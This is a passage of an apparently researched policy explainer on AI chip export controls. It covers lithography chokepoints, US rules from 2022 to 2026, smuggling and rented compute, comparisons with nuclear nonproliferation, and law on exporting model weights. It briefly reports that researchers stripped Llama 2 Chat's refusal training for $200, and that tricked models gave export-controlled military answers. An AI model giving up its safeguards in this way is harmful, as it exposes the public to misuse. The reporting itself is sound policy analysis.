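Here *λ* is the wavelength of the light and *NA* measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus. The factor *k* depends on the process and is around 0.3 in a good factory. Older, deep-ultraviolet machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and have an *NA* of 1.35, which gives lines of about 43 nanometres. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and have an *NA* of 0.33, so they can print lines of about 12 nanometres.

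Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines. A laser produces the light by hitting about 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second. Air and glass absorb light of this wavelength, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. The German company Zeiss makes the mirrors, and no other firm has matched their accuracy. A competitor would have to master all of this and then keep the machine running day and night. It took ASML about two decades to do so. The Dutch government has kept ASML from selling any EUV machines to China.

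TSMC, in Taiwan, uses these EUV machines to make nearly all the leading AI chips. Samsung and Intel have them too, so buying the machines is not enough to match TSMC. A wafer goes through more than a thousand steps, and TSMC has learned to keep errors low by making huge numbers of chips for many customers. It also leads in advanced packaging, which joins the processor to its memory with thousands of very fine connections.

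*High-bandwidth memory* (HBM) is a stack of memory chips with wiring running vertically through the silicon. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make almost all of it. A single fault can ruin a whole stack, so a newcomer wastes a lot of material. HBM matters most for inference, which depends on fetching weights quickly. Nvidia's H200 can read its entire 141 GB of HBM about 34 times a second, and ordinary memory would be many times slower.

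Nvidia designs the chips but does not make them. Design is probably the easiest stage to replace, since AMD, Google and China's Huawei all design AI chips. Nvidia's advantage comes largely from CUDA, the software that most AI developers have used for years, so switching to another chip means rewriting and retesting code. A Chinese company can do that work itself, but it still needs a factory to make the chips.

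### The American rules from 2022 to January 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, issued its first broad controls on 7 October 2022. BIS says it wanted to limit China's ability to buy or manufacture advanced chips. The controls cover chips made in Taiwan because the United States claims authority over foreign goods that depend on American technology or equipment.

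BIS rates a chip by its *total processing performance* (TPP). This is the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. The H200 performs 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832.

The 2022 rule covered chips with a TPP of at least 4,800 that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers versions of its chips with the same processing power but slower links. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the condition about links, while its *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) covered chipmaking equipment. From 17 November 2023, Chinese-owned companies also needed a licence wherever they were located. BIS restated this requirement in its *Guidance Regarding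 Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items for Entities* (2026).

Nvidia then designed the H20, which has a TPP of only 2,368. It is poorly suited to training, but its memory is faster than that of the far more powerful H100, so it works well for inference, when a trained model generates answers. A limit on processing power alone therefore missed much of what makes a chip useful for inference. In December 2024 BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory sold separately, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor* (2024).

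In its last days the Biden administration published BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and for the weights of some closed models. In May 2025, days before the framework was due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but did not formally replace it for another eighteen months. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules to stop* links this gap to the growth of data centres in countries such as Singapore, where Chinese companies could rent chips.

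In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, with the US government taking a 25% fee. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into practice in January by having BIS consider applications case by case instead of presuming refusal. An independent laboratory had to test the chips, and a product's sales to China could not exceed half its US sales. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports of Certain Advanced* (2026) gives the upper limits for eligible chips as a TPP of 21,000 and a memory bandwidth of 6,500 GB per second.

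| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) | Within the 2026 limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | About 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes, just |
| Nvidia B200 | About 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

### Approved chips and delivered chips

On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published the licence records for AI chip sales to China. According to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, about a quarter. The approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026 and covered Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. Four buyers on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies were approved for 272,000 of the chips, including 150,000 for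 Tencent.

Very few of these chips seem to have arrived. The records are marked "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that by May 2026 about ten companies had clearance to buy the H200 but none had received any. In July Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce official, told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few. Nvidia says it has since stopped them. Beijing may be part of the reason so few chips have arrived, since it had already discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20 in 2025.

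If all 879,000 chips had arrived, they would have equipped roughly one more developer the size of Mistral's biggest competitors, according to a guess by Mistral's chief scientist. The chips would have been older than those the leading developers now buy.

### Smuggling

The best-documented large smuggling case involves Super Micro, a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people connected with the company, including a co-founder. Reuters describes a scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of technology to China. GZERO Media puts the value of the servers illegally sent there at $510 million. The two figures may count different parts of the scheme. The accused allegedly set up dummy servers to fool inspectors and used a hairdryer to remove labels and serial numbers.

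A smuggling case in Taiwan allows a rough conversion from dollars to chips. In August 2026, Taiwanese authorities charged several people with smuggling 74 servers worth about $40 million, or $540,000 each. At that price, with eight chips per server, $510 million would buy about 7,500 chips and $2.5 billion about 37,000. Mistral trained Mistral Large 4 on 3,800 chips, so even 7,500 would be enough to train a strong model, although that number is tiny compared with the approved sales. Server prices vary widely, so the conversion could easily be off by a factor of two.

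Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips in two years, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in to its* (2026). American authorities are investigating whether Megaspeed diverted some of them to China, which it denies. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said the chips went to other countries, including Malaysia, and passed through Singapore only on paper. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, and the US government put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist in November 2026.

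Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had long said there was no evidence of smuggling to China. He resigned on 12 November 2026 over a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive and returned later that month. On 3 December he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips. He blamed a complicated supply chain and said Nvidia had never knowingly diverted its technology, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He also said Nvidia had found no proof against Megaspeed and was still investigating. His testimony confirms that smuggling happens but does not show how much.

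The Justice Department has brought roughly six cases, but these don't show how large the smuggling trade is, because they cover only the people the authorities caught. Once a chip is in China, American law no longer stops anyone from selling it, and Chinese universities and research institutes have bought restricted chips in publicly recorded purchases.

The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill, would require exporters to verify where advanced chips are and to report diversion. Congress had not passed it by early December 2026, though it might be added to the annual defence bill. Nvidia has opposed such a requirement, but it has built software that can indicate which country a chip is in. On 30 November it said it would require some AI data centres outside the United States to use a tracking tool.

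One way to check a chip's location is to time its replies. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip with a round-trip time of *t* milliseconds can be at most 100*t* km away. If a server in Singapore gets an answer in 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,000 km. It cannot be in Shenzhen, some 2,600 km away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. A slow reply proves less, because the network may be congested. The method also cannot detect a customer in Shenzhen remotely using a chip in Singapore.

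### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026 a Chinese company could legally rent restricted chips abroad. It could not buy them for its own subsidiary in Malaysia, but a Malaysian or Singaporean company could buy them and rent them out. In Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, large Chinese technology companies lease about 65% of data centre capacity, according to an S&P Global report cited in The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology*. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in the summer of 2026 that Moonshot had used high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand.

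BIS (2026) announced a rule against this in mid-November, and it took effect on the 19th. It contains two main controls:

- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, with an exception for American-owned buyers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies.
- Anyone supplying chips to a data centre anywhere in the world needs a licence if they know it will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another country under an American arms embargo.

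The second control also applies when a data centre that already has the chips takes on such customers. Data centres already serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The limit applies to a single site or a group of linked sites, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026).

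The rule restricts training much more than inference. Twelve million TPP is about 758 H200 chips, which would need nearly three years to train GPT-4 but could run roughly 40,000 copies of a model like Mistral Large 4, by the generous arithmetic used for Mistral's own cluster. A Chinese company could also rent just under the limit at each of several unconnected data centres. It could serve customers from all of them, though it could not easily train one large model across them.

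The legal basis of the rule on remote access is uncertain. BIS had told companies that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips And Formally Rescinds* (2026) points out that BIS had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it believed it needed legislation to get that authority. A data centre operator could use that history to challenge the rule in court.

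Companies responded to the rule before it took effect. Chinese AI companies tried to reserve capacity abroad, and Nvidia told its manufacturers to halt server shipments to four South-East Asian countries. It is too early to tell how much rented capacity Chinese companies will lose.

### How much compute each side has

Epoch AI's 2025 study of AI supercomputers found that about 75% of their total performance was in the United States and 15% in China. The study covered only an estimated 10 to 20% of the world's capacity, and Chinese owners have become more secretive about theirs. It also counted machines by location, so a cluster in Johor counted as Malaysian even if Alibaba used all of it. In January 2026, Lin Junyang, then head of Alibaba's Qwen models, suggested a wider gap, putting American computing power at 10 to 100 times China's.

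A simple formula shows what such a gap could mean in time. If the leaders have *q* times as much compute as the followers, and the compute used for frontier training grows by a factor of *g* each year, the followers reach the leaders' present level after

delay = ln *q* / ln *g* years

Epoch AI has estimated *g* at between 4 and 5. With *g* = 4.5, a fivefold gap in compute corresponds to a delay of about 13 months, and a tenfold gap to about 18 months. The Chinese lag has averaged seven months since 2023, which would correspond to a 2.4-fold gap. Chinese developers have therefore done better than their country's share of compute would suggest.

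Efficient methods and distillation may explain part of this. Chinese developers have also had rented and smuggled chips that the national totals omit, and they may use a larger share of their chips for training. The formula is also crude, because it treats a country's chips as one cluster and assumes that a model's ability depends only on training compute.

Chinese developers complain about the chip shortage. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the embargo on advanced chips was his company's problem and that money never had been. Lin, of Alibaba, said that serving customers took up most of his company's computing power, while OpenAI could devote a great deal to research. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at 20% or less. A company might exaggerate a shortage to make its models look more impressive, but Lin's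 pessimistic forecast was unlikely to help Alibaba promote its own.

### What China can make for itself

SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, has no EUV machines. It can still print finer lines than a deep-ultraviolet machine normally allows by exposing the same layer several times with slightly shifted patterns. In 2023 Huawei sold a phone with a processor that SMIC had made this way. The extra steps cost money and create more defects, which do most harm to large chips. If defects fall at random, the share of good chips is roughly

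*Y* = e^(−*AD*)

where *A* is the chip's area and *D* the number of defects per square centimetre. Suppose that one factory has 0.1 defects per square centimetre and another has 0.3. For a phone chip of 1 cm², the second factory's yield is 74% against the first's 90%. For an AI chip of 8 cm², it is only 9% against 45%. Real manufacturers save many faulty chips by switching off the damaged parts, but the formula explains why a country that can make phone processors may still struggle to make AI chips.

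Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. In September, press reports said Huawei planned to make about 600,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2026. The 910C, then its leading chip, can do roughly four-fifths as many operations per second as an H200. If Huawei met that plan, its output for the year would equal about 480,000 H200s in computing power, little more than half the number BIS approved for sale in six months.

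Some of Huawei's output also came from outside China. TSMC made more than two million processor dies that reached Huawei through an intermediary, according to a 2025 estimate by the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The November 2026 rule makes this harder to repeat by narrowing the ways a factory can treat an unapproved designer's advanced chip as not subject to the controls.

Memory is another limit. CXMT, China's main maker of memory chips, was reportedly aiming to produce HBM3 in 2026, four years after SK Hynix. Huawei said in 2025 that its next generation of AI chips would use memory it had developed itself, but this does not establish how much of that memory it can make. Press reports in December 2025 described a prototype EUV lithography machine in Shenzhen that generated extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted chips from it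 by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

More recent news suggests that Huawei is speeding up. In September 2026 it said its next AI chip would be ready in early 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule, and DeepSeek will reportedly train its next major model on Huawei's chips. The Straits Times' *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips* quotes the investor Stephen Wu as saying that Chinese companies make up for weaker chips by using more of them. This takes more electricity and money, but power in China is cheap and the state subsidises the chips. However, the approach only works if factories can make enough chips.

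### Do the controls protect a lead or build a competitor?

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced* (2026) that the November rule would help protect the American lead. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang argues that restrictions haven't slowed China's progress in AI and that they strengthen Chinese chip makers by shielding them from American competition. He says Chinese developers would keep depending on American technology if Nvidia could sell to China. Nvidia would earn billions from those sales, and Senator John Kennedy said in AP's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans as Debate over Intensifying AI Race* (2025) that he did not consider Huang an objective source.

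China would probably have pursued its own chips without the export controls, though perhaps with less urgency and fewer willing customers. It set up a national fund to build a chip industry in 2014, eight years before the controls, and its government discouraged purchases of the H20 when Nvidia was allowed to sell it. But Chinese AI companies overwhelmingly preferred Nvidia before 2022, and the controls gave Huawei customers who would otherwise have had little reason to rewrite their software for its chips.

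Huang's argument also applies much better to finished chips than to the machines that make them. An imported H200 might take an order from Huawei, whereas an imported EUV machine would help Chinese factories make more of Huawei's chips. So someone who accepts his argument could still want strict controls on equipment and HBM.

Even for finished chips, Huang's case for selling to China depends largely on whether Huawei is short of customers or factory capacity, and at present it seems to be short of capacity. As long as it can sell everything it makes, imported Nvidia chips mostly add to China's computing power and take few orders away from Huawei. If Chinese factories catch up with demand, which might happen around 2030 if EUV arrives by then, imports would start to displace Chinese chips and Huang's case would become much stronger.

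## Can chip controls do for AI what nuclear material controls did?

Controls on nuclear material mostly delayed weapons programmes. They rarely stopped a determined state, but they often exposed its programme early enough for other governments to put pressure on it. Whether chip controls can do as much depends on how closely advanced chips resemble enriched uranium, and researchers disagree about that.

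### The case for the comparison

Sastry and colleagues compare training a model with enriching uranium. Both are slow and expensive, both can produce something harmless or dangerous, and inspectors could monitor both. They suggest tracking chips from the factory to the data centre with serial numbers and inspections, as governments do with nuclear material.

Chips are easier to control than nuclear goods in one respect, because some steps in making advanced chips depend on a single company. Between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list. A government may therefore have to watch dozens of firms to block sales of centrifuge parts, but only ASML to block sales of EUV machines.

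*Superintelligence Strategy* bases its case on the importance of compute. It reports a correlation of over 95% between a model's training compute and its scores on standard tests, and compares this to how the amount of fissile material affects the size of an explosion. That comparison is loose, because less than a critical mass gives no nuclear explosion, while a model trained with half the compute is only somewhat worse. The paper also points out that chips are manufactured, so their makers can add functions that uranium cannot have. For example, a chip could work out its location from signal delays and shut down if taken to a forbidden country.

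The paper proposes chip controls mainly to keep chips away from terrorists and small pariah states. It relies on deterrence to restrain the superpowers, on the grounds that each would probably sabotage any rival AI project that threatened its survival. Its argument for treating chips like uranium therefore gives little direct support for using chip controls to hold back China.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a treaty called the Secure Chips Agreement. Its members would export large quantities of leading chips only to countries that met safety standards set by an international AI agency. Similarly, members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty may export nuclear material only under safeguards. The agreement would need few active members, since the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea hold the main chokepoints in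 the chip supply chain. It would start with a register that gave every advanced chip a unique number, followed by random audits. Unlike the current American controls, it would give China a way to earn access to chips.

Belfield also argues that chips are hard to stockpile. Plutonium stays usable for decades, but a developer has to keep buying new chips to stay competitive, so cutting off its supply would keep holding it back. The need for new chips is greater for training than for inference, because an old chip can still run a model. He accepts that his proposal would make much less sense if more compute stopped producing better models, if algorithms became much more efficient, or if developers learned to train across many scattered sites.

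### The case against

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that no input to AI is as easy to keep from others as plutonium or enriched uranium. It describes the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only while its members control something that nobody else can get. Smugglers already get chips past the controls, Chinese companies have good reason to replace their foreign suppliers, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs. The essay says export controls can still delay the technology's spread but cannot stop it.

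Controlling nuclear materials was harder than the essay suggests. It describes nuclear technology as dependent on finite, geographically concentrated raw materials, but the failed attempt to buy up the world's uranium showed that ore was too common to control. The bottleneck was the plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium, and people can learn to build those, as they can learn to build chip factories.

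The essay's point about strategic value is harder to answer. Even one old, crude bomb changes how other states treat its owner, but an old AI model has very little effect. AI becomes more useful gradually as it improves, so controls have no single step to prevent. According to the essay, superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly everything) might create such a step, but this is unproven.

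Klyman and Piliero add that nuclear technology has a clear line between civilian and military use. A power station can run without anyone making bomb-grade uranium, whereas an AI model that helps chemists find new medicines could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. The nuclear line is less clear than they suggest, since France reprocesses spent fuel for civilian purposes, and enriching uranium to 4% for a power station already takes about two-thirds of the work needed to reach 90%. But an inspector can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, and no measurement of a chip shows whether its user is designing medicines or poisons. Klyman and Piliero agree that chip controls can limit who builds the leading models. They doubt that anything can contain a model once it is out, so they would prefer governments to agree on rules of conduct, as the United States and the Soviet Union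 did to prevent incidents at sea.

A third objection concerns liberty. *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, a blog post by someone who says they helped advise the US government on chip export controls, points out that uranium has only two large-scale uses, bombs and electricity. A government can therefore control uranium without watching what people do with their electricity. Chips do general-purpose work themselves, so separating forbidden uses from permitted ones means watching the users. The writer spent months looking for a technical method that would catch only the dangerous uses and keep the rest private, and concluded that there probably isn't one. Strict controls would also give great power to whoever ran them. The writer still thinks some export controls and identity checks on customers are justified.

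Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* responds to fears that Plan A would lead to a surveillance state. Plan A is a proposed deal that would let the United States and China know where all the AI chips are. Chip factories, their customers and data centres would have to register and accept inspections. The blog compares this with American rules on addictive medicines such as Xanax, which are a nuisance for manufacturers and pharmacies but have not created a police state. Phones and laptops would be exempt for now. By Plan A's estimate, training one frontier model would take 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers, and nobody could link up that many in secret.

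The Xanax comparison does not fully answer the other writer's objection to monitoring users, because pharmacies have to record each sale to a patient in a database that doctors can search. The two writers are partly discussing different controls. A regulator can count the chips in a large data centre without learning anything about its customers' work, but would need to know something about that work to enforce a ban on certain kinds of training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes software that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. Nobody has systematically tested it against users who disguise their work, and it would not show what a model was for.

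### Comparing the features

The table compares the features that matter most for control. A policy that worked for uranium may fail for chips, but Hatz points out that learning why would still be useful.

| Feature | Nuclear material | AI chips and models | Which is easier to control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of suppliers | 6 to 59 makers for each dual-use item | One maker of EUV machines, and one company that makes nearly all the leading AI chips | Chips, because fewer companies have to cooperate |
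| Detectability | Radioactive, but a small centrifuge plant is easy to hide | A chip gives off no telltale radiation, but a large data centre uses a lot of power and gives off heat | Nuclear material in transit, but chips once they are in a large cluster |
| Civilian demand | Mostly for power stations, which rarely need bomb-grade material | Companies in every industry want the same chips | Nuclear material, because a ban on the dangerous grade costs civilians little |
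| Fixed threshold | Physics sets the critical mass for a given design | The compute needed for a given ability keeps falling | Nuclear material, because the limit stays valid |
| Diluting or metering | A plant can dilute bomb-grade uranium into reactor fuel | Engineers have proposed chips that meter their own use, but have no working prototype | Nuclear material at present |
| Life of the chokepoint | Most states could now build a basic centrifuge, on Kemp's view | China might make its own EUV machines around 2030, and most other countries have no prospect of doing so | Chips for most countries, but perhaps not for China |
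| Copying the end product | Every bomb needs its own material | Anyone with the weights can copy them | Nuclear material, by a wide margin |

Sastry and colleagues note that chips are harder to detect at borders than uranium because they are not radioactive, so officials cannot screen cargo for them in the same way. A finished cluster, though, is much easier to find than a centrifuge plant because it uses more power. Mistral's cluster used about 10 megawatts, whereas Kemp thought a single diesel generator could run a centrifuge plant able to supply one bomb a year. But as Ansari notes, power use alone does not show whether a cluster is training AI or simulating the climate.

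Uranium can also be made less dangerous by diluting it, and AI models have no equally effective safeguard. Mixing 1 kg of uranium enriched to 90% with about 26 kg of natural uranium gives 27 kg of reactor fuel at 4%, and making a bomb from that fuel would require an enrichment plant. The nearest equivalent for an AI model is training it to refuse dangerous requests. Sastry and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers removed this training from Meta's open-weight Llama 2 Chat with one chip and $200.

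Metered chips might partly make up for this. In one design that Ansari reviews, a chip contains 10,000 tiny security circuits, each with an allowance of computation. When the allowance runs out, the circuits disable parts of the chip until the owner gets a new licence. Each circuit would have at most 40,000 transistors, so together they would make up about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an H100. A government could then limit the use of chips it had already approved for export, which it cannot do with exported uranium.

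Ansari cites an estimate that such chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough of them were in use. A project that began at the end of 2026 would finish between 2032 and 2034. By then, China might have its own EUV machines and less need for foreign chips. Many states would also object to letting another government turn off their computers. The IAEA can inspect a member's reactor with its consent but cannot shut it down remotely.

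### A threshold that keeps moving

The critical mass of plutonium for a given bomb design is the same today as in 1945. The compute needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls as researchers find better methods. If efficiency improves by a factor of *e* each year, a model that takes *C*₀ operations to train today will take

*C*(*t*) = *C*₀/*e*ᵗ

operations after *t* years. The table applies this to a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today, about five times as many as GPT-4. The last column uses 758 H200 chips, roughly the most that a data centre may provide to Chinese companies without a licence under the American rule of November 2026.

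| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed in three years | H100 chips needed to finish in 100 days | Time on 758 H200 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ | About 39,000 | 14 years |
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | About 1,400 | 190 days |
| 4 times | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | About 600 | 80 days |
| 6 times | 4.6 × 10²³ | About 180 | 24 days |

A limit that makes such a training run infeasible in 2026 would therefore allow it by the end of 2029, even at the lowest of these three rates.

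The rates are assumptions, and the true rate is uncertain. Cheaper chips may account for some of the fourfold yearly fall in training costs that Toby Ord cites. Astral Codex Ten says the price of computation falls by 30% a year. If Ord's figure includes this, better methods alone cut costs by a factor of about 2.8 a year. Tripling efficiency in a year would take between one and two gains as large as the halving of compute that Moonshot reported with Muon.

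Measuring the rate is difficult because some methods help large models more than small ones, and because progress may be faster in programming than in general knowledge. Distillation also distorts the figures, since a student model seems to need little training compute only when the compute used to train its teacher is left out. The choice of rate matters a great deal, because after three years a sixfold annual gain compounds to eight times as much as a threefold one.

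This makes it hard to write a compute threshold into law, because a single number cannot both keep up with frontier models and mark a fixed level of danger. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise this to 10²⁶, since frontier models use more compute every year. But a regulator who wants to keep watching the abilities that 10²⁵ operations produced when the law was passed would have to lower the threshold, which would bring in more and more universities and small companies with harmless projects.

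Developers can also stay under a threshold without any general progress in efficiency. Ansari describes a company that trains a large model above the threshold, never releases it, and distils it into a smaller one below it. Fine-tuning, a short round of further training on an existing model, is hard for regulators to track because it usually takes less than 1% of the original compute.

### The frontier rises too

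Sastry and colleagues reply that efficiency also helps the leading developers. As long as more compute produces better models, the best models will come from the few developers with the most chips, and governments can still regulate those developers.

Suppose that training efficiency triples every year and that the compute used in the largest training runs quadruples every year (doubling every six months). After three years, the leader's largest run has grown from 10²⁶ to 6.4 × 10²⁷ operations. With the efficiency gains, it is equivalent to 1,728 of today's largest runs (64 × 27). A rival still limited to 10²⁶ operations gets the equivalent of 27. The rival now has a much better model than anyone has today, but it uses 1/64 of the leader's compute, when three years earlier the two were equal.

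The widening gap can reassure a government that wants to stay ahead of a rival's military or economy. It should be much less reassuring to a government that fears someone will use a model to make a pathogen, because a training run 27 times as large as today's largest may be more than enough for that.

Some dangerous abilities may never have needed much compute. Sastry and colleagues cite AlphaFold 2, a specialised program that predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can. Training it took fewer than 10²³ operations, under 1% of the number used for GPT-4. An American executive order of 2023, since revoked, addressed this problem by setting the reporting threshold for models trained on biological sequences at 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the general threshold.

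Training across many small sites would weaken the reply further, because governments would have no large cluster to find. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters this way, over ordinary internet connections. But according to Astral Codex Ten, the largest successful run of this kind reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale and still used specialised AI chips.

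### What chip controls can achieve

Chip controls can delay a rival's next model, though probably by months. Suppose the leaders have *q* times as much compute as the followers, both sides' compute grows by a factor of *g* a year, and both use the same improving methods. The followers then reach the leaders' present level after

delay = ln *q* / (ln *g* + ln *e*) years

With *g* = 4.5, in the middle of Epoch AI's range, the results are:

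| Leaders' advantage in compute | Delay if efficiency triples each year | Delay if it rises sixfold |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 7 months | 6 months |
| 10 times | 11 months | 8 months |
| 100 times | 21 months | 17 months |

The first row roughly matches the American and Chinese shares of computing power. Its lag is much closer to the average Chinese lag of seven months than the 13 months that the formula gives without efficiency. The match may be partly luck, since the data on those shares are incomplete and followers do not get every new method at once. But it suggests that the spread of good methods is enough to explain Chinese developers' results.

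Each further doubling of the compute gap adds only about three months to the followers' delay. Freezing the followers' compute would delay them more. With a fifth of the leaders' compute, they would need 11 to 18 months to reach the leaders' present level through better methods alone, and they would fall further behind every year. No government has come close to imposing such a freeze, and smuggling, rented chips and Huawei's own production make one unlikely for China.

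Chip controls have a more direct effect on how many copies of a model a rival can run. Halving the rival's chips halves the number of copies it can run, whether it trained the model or stole it. Chips most resemble fissile material in this respect. A government with stolen weights and few chips is a little like the Soviet Union in 1945, which had the design of the American bomb but no plutonium.

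The comparison fails for small users. A plutonium bomb needs at least a critical mass, but four chips are enough to run Mistral Large 4. That is about 1/220,000 of the chips that the US government approved for sale to China between December 2025 and May 2026. Customs officers and inspectors might notice ten thousand missing chips, but they could hardly keep track of every four. Chip controls are therefore poorly suited to keeping a finished model from terrorists, which is the purpose *Superintelligence Strategy* gives them. The paper also recommends that developers guard their weights much better, which probably matters more against small groups.

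Chip controls cannot recall a model that people have already copied. Even a chip that needed a licence to keep working would run a stolen model like any other program, and the millions of chips already in use need no licence. Sastry and colleagues accept that controls on compute may only delay the spread of an ability. Governments and companies would have to build defences in the meantime.

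## Can law decide who receives a model's weights?

A government can forbid a developer to hand over its weights, because export law covered information long before modern AI. Customs officers can't stop a weights file at the border as they can a chip, because they never see it cross.

### What counts as an export

The main American export rules, the Export Administration Regulations, cover goods, software and "technology", which means information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Emailing this information abroad is an export, and so is revealing it to a foreigner inside the United States. If an engineer in Texas gives a restricted chip design to a French colleague in the same office, that is a *deemed export* to France, unless the colleague is a US permanent resident.

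Under the deemed-export rule, the engineer has to reveal the technology itself. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that in 2016 BIS, which enforces the regulations, said that a brief look at an item is not necessarily enough and that potential access is not enough. The rule also excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

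Export controls mostly exempt published information. The usual reason, according to Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, is that controlling what anyone can already get would be futile and would hamper research and public debate. Open-weight models appear to fit this exemption. If a government required a licence to export weights but kept the exemption, a developer might need permission to send them to one foreign laboratory but not to post them online for the whole world.

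*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) separates controls on a model's weights, on its answers and on any use of the running model. The weights fit export law best because they are the technology itself. A control on them would hardly affect customers of a closed model, who never receive the weights, but it could deny access to the developer's own foreign researchers.

A model's answers can also contain controlled information. The Law Reform Institute asked models from four American developers plain questions about military equipment. Just Security reports that every model gave at least one answer that American arms-export rules would probably restrict, although the testers didn't build anything to check that the answers were right. The developer could be liable even if a user had tricked the model, because civil liability for export violations does not depend on fault.

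### The rule of January 2025

According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule required a licence to send a closed model's weights to any country if the model was trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes a large exception under which companies based in the United States and certain allied countries could send such weights abroad without a licence, except to countries under an American arms embargo. The rule would have let an American company run its best model in an allied data centre while keeping the file out of China. It also covered some weights trained abroad on chips made with American technology.

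BIS called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" when abandoning it and promised a simpler one, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. The replacement rule deals with chips and rented computing power.

### The letter of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners, for finding and fixing software flaws.

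Three days later Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence before it exported or transferred either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times, quotes the order. Commerce can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, without the public consultation that a general rule needs.

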